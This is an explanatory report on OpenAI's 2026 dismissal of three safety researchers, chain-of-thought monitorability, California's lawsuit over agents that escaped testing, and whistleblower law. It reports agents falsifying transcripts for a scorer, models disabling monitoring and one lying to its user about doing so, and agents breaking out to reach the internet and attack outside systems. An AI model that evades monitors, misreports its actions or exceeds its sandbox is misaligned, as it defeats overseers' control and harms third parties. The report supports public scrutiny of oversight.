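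The value of an early alarm also depends on how many false ones come with it. In a hypothetical test, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 harmless runs would raise 200 false alarms, and staff might dismiss the real one along with them. To judge OpenAI's result, an outsider would need to know the false-alarm rate and the exact moment that the company counted as the breach.

Live agents, unlike recorded ones, can also respond to being watched. In July some agents falsified parts of their transcripts because they thought a scorer would read them. Agents that knew about a monitor might do the same, and the pilot had shown that OpenAI's earlier system was vulnerable to such evasion. New safeguards can also fail without it. In September, The New York Times reported, OpenAI revealed that its latest model had broken through new safeguards to reach the internet, and a review then found other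 unauthorised access that nobody had detected at the time.

A replay also doesn't show how people would respond to the alert. Thirty hours would have been plenty of time to stop the test if someone with the authority to stop it had understood the alert and been willing to delay the work. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI's responders had traced an alert to agents using a message board, but the test continued.

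## OpenAI's leak investigation and the dismissal of three safety researchers, 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the AI safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said all three had mishandled sensitive information. They denied it, and Balesni wrote that he believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Neither side has published the records that would show who is right.

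### The researchers and their concern

Korbak worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, or how easily a person or another model can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Balesni worked on the same subject and on tests of whether models behave as intended. He had earlier helped found Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive the people who use and test them. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

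Before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni were lead authors of a 2025 paper urging AI companies to preserve the ability to read a model's chain of thought. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

They were concerned about how developers design new models. A language model passes information through a series of layers to produce a token, which is a word or part of one. It can do only a limited amount of reasoning in one pass, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate step, which it can read back and a monitor can also read.

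Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains how OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, partly gets around this limit. The model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so some layers run at least twice before the model writes the next token. A model that runs through 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, with less memory. But it can also do more of its thinking before it writes anything down.

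OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, that monitorability had fallen substantially. Recurrent depth may not be the only reason, since more capable models may need to write less. Korbak had been trying to find the cause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That was some reassurance about Astra, but the researchers also worried that OpenAI or a competitor would take the technique much further.

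### From the Astra article to the dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but shared the worry about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. By 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) was asking OpenAI about "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" by name. The public knew about the technique before OpenAI dismissed anyone, but the company still had engineering details to protect.

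Within weeks of the article, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak, according to The Wall Street Journal. In September, its security team called in Korbak, Balesni, Wang and others, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research that summer and one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

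The officers found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* also dates the dismissals to that day, but that may only be when they became public. The three researchers, whom OpenAI did not name at first, wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. On 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI strongly agreed with their recommendations. The researchers published their letter the next day.

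OpenAI replied on 9 October in a public statement, which The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. The company said its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", which it did not describe. It denied that the dismissals were connected to raising safety concerns, and said it would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

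In answers to reporters, OpenAI also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (KJZZ, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). In these answers, OpenAI did not identify a document, a message or a date.

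OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a reasonable basis for not publishing accusations against former staff, but it doesn't explain why the company would not give the three researchers the details privately. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled, and the company did not contradict this in its statement. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with any specific concerns. The company may have been reluctant to give them material for a lawsuit.

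### Korbak's communication with METR

OpenAI had made Korbak its technical point of contact for METR during the inquiry into the attack. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted to help with the logs, through both OpenAI's Slack workspace and Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal.

Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason for his dismissal was the way he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details of what he had said or done. He later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had objected to his dealing with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni also said that OpenAI's leaders had cited their disappearing messages. These accounts are consistent if OpenAI objected to how Korbak sent messages rather than to a particular secret in them. But OpenAI says that the use of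 Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals, and it has not said whether it believes Korbak disclosed anything confidential.

Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect old conversations if someone steals a phone, but they also remove evidence that could have cleared him. Sutskever had taken a similar precaution in 2023 when he sent the board his memo about Altman. A missing message doesn't show that its sender leaked anything, but deleting work messages could break a company's rules.

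The two sides also disagree about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni reply in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the Hugging Face inquiry was unprecedented and that the company was still developing its internal policies during the work. They say Korbak made every effort to follow the policies as they stood at the time. Both sides could be partly right, since OpenAI could have had a clear rule against unapproved messaging apps but no settled rule about what staff could tell an evaluator.

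### Balesni's proposal on monitorability

During the summer, Greenblatt drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included Pachocki and about two dozen others. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing a copy.

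Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, and he denies ever having shared any.

His account could be checked against whatever permission he received. A manager might have approved a conversation with Greenblatt without expecting Balesni to send him a document. People can also disagree about whether a document still contains secrets. A proposal to limit how many times a model may reuse its layers would contain no code, but a competitor might learn from it what OpenAI was trying. The three say that Balesni kept his managers informed throughout. OpenAI has not said whether he had authorisation or exceeded it.

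For OpenAI's suspicion about Greenblatt to be correct, an employee must have given him confidential information, and he must have passed it to The Information. Greenblatt told The Wall Street Journal that he was not the source and never shares confidential information with reporters. Even if that is true, an employee could still have broken OpenAI's rules by sharing confidential information with him.

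The three deny both steps. They say they don't know who leaked the information, and that the article damaged their attempts to get companies to agree on limits. The second point is a fairly good argument that they had no motive to leak, because companies are unlikely to discuss their designs with people they expect to talk to the press. It doesn't rule out a leak by someone who cared about the same issue and thought publicity would help.

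OpenAI has not publicly said whether it found The Information's source. It also had other security concerns. The Free Press Journal mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi national accused of bugging sensitive discussions in the company's meeting rooms.

### Wang and the executive's inbox

Wang says OpenAI gave her one reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her this access so she could help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her phone's mail app combined the two inboxes, and in September she mistakenly opened a sensitive email addressed to the executive. She says she told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to remove her access and did not share the contents.

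OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. That suggests OpenAI objected to something Wang did with it, but the company has not said what. Wang told the newspaper that OpenAI had accused her of accessing the inbox repeatedly, whereas her public explanation centres on a single email. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because someone using a combined inbox could easily open several messages by accident.

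Wang's case is probably the easiest of the three to check. Her requests to IT and her message to the executive should have left dated records, and the mail system may have logged what she opened. If those records match her account, she made the kind of good-faith mistake that OpenAI says it forgives, but the company has a much stronger case if they show that she read the executive's mail for months.

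The researchers also mentioned a rumour inside OpenAI about a "shared board-level memo". They said that nobody at the company had raised it with them and that it rested on a mistaken assumption. It is unclear whether this memo is related to the further breach of trust that OpenAI mentioned the next day.

### Why the leak inquiry could not settle the safety question

People investigating a leak look at phones, access logs and drafts. Investigating the researchers' concern would require comparing otherwise similar models with and without recurrent depth. Investigators could measure how often a chain-of-thought monitor catches bad behaviour in each, then estimate how much further OpenAI could take the technique before monitoring stopped working. They would also need to ask whether the executives who approved Astra had seen such results.

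OpenAI could not answer those questions with anything on Korbak's phone. Proof that he had given away the whole design of Astra, or that he had told nobody, would not show how hard the model was to monitor or whether the technique was harmful.

OpenAI and the three researchers agree on much of the safety question. Besides OpenAI's own admission about Astra, Understanding AI cites an independent test that found the model had 8.6 times better odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought than the next best model. In its reply to the letter, OpenAI agreed that preserving monitorability would take a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. They disagree about how much more monitorability a company may give up. The researchers want OpenAI and its competitors to stop any development that would reduce it further for as long as the companies rely on monitoring for safety.

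Later events made the concern look more urgent. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one, Astra reportedly lied to the user about having done so. By then, OpenAI had dismissed one of the people investigating why Astra was harder to monitor.

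### How to tell a breach from retaliation

An employee can break a rule and still be a victim of retaliation. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40 OpenAI employees messaged outside researchers on Signal against company policy, and that the company dismissed only the three who had campaigned on safety. All 40 would have broken the rule, so the campaigning would probably explain why only those three lost their jobs.

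OpenAI could also have made an honest mistake. Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". In that case the three would be innocent, and the company would have acted in good faith.

Several facts count against the view that the dismissals were retaliation. Korbak had said publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. The company had also put him on the team working with METR despite his warnings about its access. By the researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer calling for slower AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed them in large numbers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, also argues that firing these three for their safety advocacy would have been "deeply stupid". It would have drawn attention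 to the subject that OpenAI supposedly wanted them to drop.

OpenAI dismissed three people at the same hour, apparently for different reasons, and all three had been prominent in the same internal debates. This looks suspicious but may have an innocent explanation. Staff who work closely with outside evaluators have the most opportunities to break rules about outside contact, and they are also likely to be among the strongest advocates of outside scrutiny. Safety researchers could therefore become the main suspects even in an honest leak investigation.

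Four kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations.

| Evidence | Would support OpenAI | Would support retaliation | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the policies | A dated rule that clearly banned what each person did | A vague rule, or one that OpenAI wrote or changed afterwards | OpenAI calls the policies clear but has not said which ones it means |
| Authorisations to speak to evaluators | Limits on content or channels that the researchers exceeded | Managers' approval of the same contacts and channels | Balesni says he had permission; neither side has published it |
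| Treatment of comparable staff | Similar penalties for others who did the same | Milder treatment of people who had not pressed the company on safety | Security staff questioned other employees; what happened to them is unknown |
| Timing of the decision | Executives decided after reviewing the evidence | Executives discussed removing the three before the leak inquiry began | About a week passed between the phone checks and the dismissals |

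How OpenAI treated the other employees may be the most revealing, because it questioned them in the same inquiry, under the same rules. If some of them had also used Signal with outsiders but kept their jobs, the company would need to explain why. It might have a good reason, such as a difference in how sensitive the shared information was.

METR might be able to clarify what it had agreed with OpenAI about channels and what it received from Korbak. KJZZ reported that METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

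### The dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov in 2024

Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first to leave OpenAI under suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 The Information reported that the company had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the matter, and it was not clear what the two had allegedly leaked.

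Both men had worked on OpenAI's effort to control very capable AI, although Izmailov had since moved to reasoning research. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. OpenAI was already strengthening its defences against leaks. In early 2024 it had advertised for an "insider risk investigator", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information*.

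Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal. He has also claimed that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board, as thezvi recounts. A dismissal can be both a response to a breach and retaliation. By his own account, Aschenbrenner gave outsiders a document, which OpenAI had grounds to object to, but it may not have dismissed a less troublesome employee for the same thing.

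Politics may also have been a motive. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman, and he appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer. This is weak evidence, because Leike and Kokotajlo also appear not to have signed, and both later resigned.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which act led to his dismissal, whereas the researchers dismissed in 2026 say they received no such details. Because he knew the accusation, he could answer it, and outsiders could judge whether sharing such a document deserved dismissal. In thezvi's view, this openness made OpenAI look worse, and that may have influenced how it handled the later case. This is speculation, but withholding details would be a rational response from a company that wanted to limit criticism.

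Much less is known about Izmailov. Two episodes involving five people are too few to show that OpenAI uses leak inquiries against safety researchers. Testing that would require knowing how many employees in other departments OpenAI had investigated for leaks, and how many of those it had dismissed.

### What happened after October

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The three researchers had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, which it did not do. But according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all three criticised the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access. The assessors would come for short pilots, with no access to Slack and limits on whom they could talk to.

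One condition bars Apollo from publishing information from its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but if an employee describes a real problem that left no written trace, the public might learn only that the company declined to confirm something.

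In their letter, the researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back or for an independent review of their dismissals, though the board's Safety and Security Committee could have commissioned one.

By late November 2026, no lawsuit, agency complaint, independent review or settlement over the dismissals appears to have become public, though a confidential complaint or settlement could exist. It is uncertain whether any whistleblower law covers the three researchers. If they sued, they could ask a court to order OpenAI to produce its policies and the executives' messages about the decision, as Musk's lawyers did for documents about Altman's dismissal.

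## Subpoenas, lawsuits and hearings: inquiries from outside the company

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. The recipient can object or ask a court to narrow it, but can't just refuse. OpenAI could have refused to let METR examine the attack on Hugging Face, because no subpoena was involved. California served a subpoena on OpenAI in autumn 2026 and then sued the company. State lawyers say OpenAI still handed over very little, so the case is partly a dispute over access to the evidence.

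### California's subpoena

By the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation into the attack and served the subpoena. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), it was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. Bonta also invited anyone with information to contact his office. An insider could describe a document to the office without copying it, and the state could then demand the document from OpenAI.

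California's attorney general can issue this kind of subpoena before suing anyone. If the recipient doesn't comply, the state can ask a judge to order compliance, and a recipient who defies that order risks being held in contempt. The threshold for issuing one is low. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out that the subpoena did not mean investigators had found a violation.

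OpenAI told CBS News, in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, that it looked forward to providing information. About seven weeks later, on 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, its commercial arm. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

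*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate. A company can give a long and useful briefing without handing over any internal records, and investigators then can't check the briefing against its sources. But seven weeks is a short time for a large document request, and lawyers routinely negotiate over what to produce first. A judge would need to see the exact requests, the deadlines and the letters between the two sides to tell obstruction from ordinary delay.

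### What California alleges

The state's lawyers made the allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims they think are true but do not know firsthand. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when International Business Times UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

California's main factual claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards to test them, and used a flawed test environment without proper oversight. The state also says the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state blames a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies.

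A claim about culture is hard to prove from logs of what agents did. Better evidence would be schedules, budgets and messages that show how managers chose between finishing a test and making it safer. An obvious place to start is the emails that two employees reportedly sent to executives before the attack. The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The lawsuit could therefore cover how the company treated warnings as well as whether they were right.

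Much of the published case rests on what OpenAI has already admitted. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two of these admissions, OpenAI's October disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring and its research, published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. These are fairly reliable because they hurt the company, but they don't establish what its executives knew in July. Using them in a lawsuit may make other developers more reluctant to publish such findings voluntarily.

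At least one allegation seems to conflict with OpenAI's published account. The state says OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI said in its August technical report that an internal alert on 19 July led it to the attack. Dated alerts and messages between the two companies should show whether one account is wrong or the accounts describe different moments in the discovery.

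### The count of more than 80 incidents

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the state's investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It may have given the number in a briefing, if its subpoena responses were as thin as the state claims. NPR reported that the total was higher than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

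The company itself reported the 80 incidents, and International Business Times UK cautions that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest that the others were similar. OpenAI says it has identified no other incident as severe. Myrow reports that the state disputes this and points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

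Without a definition of losing control, outsiders can't tell who has the better argument. An incident might be one agent opening a forbidden web page or 700 agents attacking a company. A useful list would give the date of each incident, the model involved, the systems it reached, how staff discovered the incident and whom they told. The last two details would help show whether OpenAI's internal channels worked.

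### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's first claim against OpenAI uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the state doesn't need to prove that OpenAI broke a law written for AI. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state generally has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that a particular customer lost money.

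Bonta's lawyers say OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. These assurances may be the easiest part of the case to check, because each has a date and a court can compare it with OpenAI's logs and emails from the same period. An employee's warning that monitoring was inadequate would be powerful evidence if executives received it before the company told the public otherwise.

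The state also objects that OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. This raises a harder legal question, because anti-hacking laws commonly require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, and nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. A judge would have to decide whether OpenAI is still responsible for their actions, perhaps because it knew they might escape.

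The second claim is for public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Public nuisance law suits a safety case because a judge can order a defendant to remove a danger before it causes a disaster. OpenAI could answer that its agents have not attacked most of the systems the state worries about, such as hospitals and power grids.

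Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors when they knew it was hazardous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to a drug company's marketing of opioids. The California decision is more relevant to OpenAI, which is based in that state, and it is another reason why what the company knew is important.

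Bonta is asking for an order changing how OpenAI develops and tests its models, the return of money or profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalties might be small. If a court counted exactly 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000.

A judge might instead count misleading statements, or the customers they reached, and arrive at a much larger sum. But an order to stop a test whenever monitoring fails would probably affect OpenAI more than a fine would.

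OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Anthropic and Meta have reported that their own systems got into places they shouldn't have. This could help OpenAI if it shows that reasonable precautions would not have prevented the attack. But a widely recognised danger is easier to foresee, and a competitor's failure does not make OpenAI's assurances about monitoring true. OpenAI also points to its stronger safeguards and the technical and independent reports it has published, but those reports do not answer several of the questions California is now asking.

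### How courts handle trade secrets

A lawsuit can lead to discovery, in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before the trial. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". OpenAI will want to protect its trade secrets, and courts have several ways to do that without excluding the evidence.

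California's evidence rules let the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or cause other injustice. OpenAI would first have to show that the material is a trade secret. The state would then have to show why it needs the material to prove its case, and the judge would consider whether restricting access could protect both interests.

Courts usually handle confidential material through a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. The court can punish anyone who violates the order. Often, only the lawyers and approved experts may see the most sensitive material. They might have to read code in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection, with limits on what they can print. In an AI case, the hard part would be finding experts who understand OpenAI's systems but don't work for a competitor. If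 the two sides can't agree on an expert, a judge can appoint a neutral one.

A California judge can seal a court record from the public only after finding an interest strong enough to override the public's right of access, and must seal no more than necessary. For example, the judge might seal a paragraph describing a model's design but leave public an email complaining that nobody was monitoring the model. This test doesn't apply to documents exchanged in discovery that nobody uses at trial or to support a ruling on the merits. Those can stay private, so Bonta's lawyers may learn far more than the public does.

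If the two sides disagree about whether something is a trade secret, a judge can read it in private, a procedure called *in camera* review. But California judges generally can't order a company to show them a communication with its lawyer so they can decide whether it is privileged. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the state's supreme court protected an outside lawyer's opinion letter from such review, even though the letter drew on interviews with the company's managers.

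This protection could matter in California's case because outside lawyers helped OpenAI investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may be able to withhold the lawyers' analysis, but forwarding an alert from 27 June to a law firm later would not make the alert privileged. A party that withholds documents normally has to list them in enough detail for its opponent to challenge the claim of privilege. The list itself can reveal that a lawyer reviewed an incident on a particular date.

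Discovery has already made some of OpenAI's internal disputes public. In Musk's lawsuit, for instance, Sutskever had to answer questions under oath about his memo on Altman. Myrow warns that a court case brings such information to light only if the parties don't settle before trial. Bonta could still require a public list of incidents as a condition of settlement, but he could also accept promises of better safeguards and leave the list private.

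### Inquiries with less power

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman with 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three fired safety researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. According to Constantin, they also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, including staff who spoke to safety groups or oversight bodies.

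The letter set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI had no legal duty to meet it. It is unclear whether the company replied. Casar's party was in the minority in the House, so its members could not issue a committee subpoena without Republican support.

A company that answers voluntarily can leave out relevant information. OpenAI replied to an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, but the lawmakers later complained that the reply had not mentioned the employees' warnings about monitoring. The omission wasn't necessarily dishonest, since a company may answer only what it is asked. A subpoena for every message to executives about monitoring would make such an omission much harder.

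State attorneys general can also make informal demands. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records, according to Myrow. A preservation demand gives no access to the records, but it would make it harder for the company to claim later that it had deleted them without expecting a lawsuit. A coalition of attorneys general also demanded more openness. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, wrongly implies in its description of the breach that OpenAI had released the experimental model involved. Officials who rely on public accounts can make such mistakes even when their concern is sound.

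The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices nationwide, has much stronger tools. It can send a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, and ask a federal court to enforce it. Its inquiry covers the whole industry, so it could compare OpenAI's monitoring with that of its competitors and check the company's claim that California has singled it out. But FTC investigations can take years, and the agency usually keeps them confidential while they continue.

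Three other inquiries are more public. Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. An Australian parliamentary hearing discussed the break-in at the health statistics portal, and the New York City Council held a hearing on the risks of AI. It is unclear what these inquiries have obtained from OpenAI beyond what it had already published.

| Inquiry | Power to compel | Main limit |
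|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Subpoenas before a lawsuit, discovery during one | The state must persuade a judge if OpenAI resists |
| FTC | Civil investigative demands that a federal court can enforce | Slow, and mostly confidential |
| Fifteen states' preservation demand | None by itself | Protects records without opening them |
| House Democrats' letter | None | OpenAI can ignore it or answer selectively |
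| Hawley's Senate probe | None for a senator alone; a committee can subpoena under its own rules | Needs the committee's authority and the will to enforce it |
| Australian parliamentary hearing | Committees can generally summon witnesses and documents | Hard to enforce against executives in California |
| New York City Council hearing | Council committees can require testimony and documents | Jurisdiction is tied to the city's affairs |

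The agent in the Australian inquiry entered a government system, so Australian officials may hold their own records of what it did and when anyone noticed. A committee can question those officials without OpenAI's cooperation, and their records could provide an independent check on at least one of the more than 80 incidents.

Earlier state inquiries into ChatGPT's effects on users may also turn up warnings from insiders. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, and its Attorney General's Office alleges that they disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company. That month, 42 attorneys general subpoenaed documents on subjects including OpenAI's models and company policies, as Lyn (2026) reported in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. Florida has since asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from working on frontier models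 without outside oversight, so its case now overlaps with California's.

### What Jacob Coxon could say in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He posted his concerns on X, where they reached more than 100 million people overnight. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also warned that some people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

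Coxon did not need to reveal a trade secret to say any of this. The statements Huamani reported are about Coxon's own judgement, the companies' priorities and the beliefs of people in the field, and they do not identify a model, an internal document or a particular test. An insider can usually discuss published incidents in the same way and explain why they seem serious, though a non-disparagement clause may forbid this.

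Coxon's account has some value as evidence because he had worked at both companies and could compare them, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. But three insiders are too few to establish what most of the staff think, and people who agree with a resignation post are not a representative sample. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflicted. To test that claim against Coxon's, an investigator would need to look at particular decisions, such as a release the company delayed or a safeguard it dropped to meet a deadline.

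Sworn testimony would have two advantages over posts on X. A witness who knowingly lies can face prosecution, and a questioner can ask which events the witness saw and which they heard about from someone else. A subpoena can also help an insider who is willing to talk, because a private confidentiality agreement generally doesn't excuse a witness from answering a lawful question. A committee or judge can hear the most sensitive answers in private.

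A witness who testifies under oath that AI may kill people by 2030 is still making a forecast. The testimony can show that the witness is sincerely worried, and perhaps that colleagues are too, but not how likely the disaster is. It also can't show that a company skipped a specific test unless the witness knew about that test or could say where to find the records. Bonta's lawyers might learn more from an engineer who knows which team keeps the list of incidents than from one who is certain of a disaster by 2030.

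## Laws that protect AI workers who report danger

An engineer who knows where a company keeps its list of incidents may be willing to tell an attorney general, but will first want to know whether the company could lawfully fire them for it. In California, that depends on the engineer's job, what they believe is wrong and whom they tell. European Union law covers more people and, under certain conditions, protects even a report to a journalist. Congress has not yet passed a law specifically to protect AI workers who report danger.

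### Who California's SB 53 protects

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the text in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

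The whistleblower provisions protect a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death, injury or property loss
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
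- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

A researcher who builds monitors for AI agents very probably qualifies under the definition, but an engineer who maintains servers and happens to notice that someone has switched a monitor off may not. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees.

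The bill was once broader. A California Legislature analysis of what appears to be an earlier version refers simply to "an employee". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Many of the excluded employees can still rely on an older California law, so "illusion" is too strong, but contractors and people who have left gained little.

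Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by writing to each of them at least once a year. A company that writes to them must first identify them, and its mailing list could later help someone prove that they were covered.

### The danger and the permitted recipients

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53's safety and transparency rules.

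SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion. The risk counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

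SB 53's threshold of 50 people harmed in a single incident excludes some serious concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A product could harm many children in separate incidents without meeting the threshold in any of them, so SB 53 might not have covered her warning, whatever the real reason for her dismissal.

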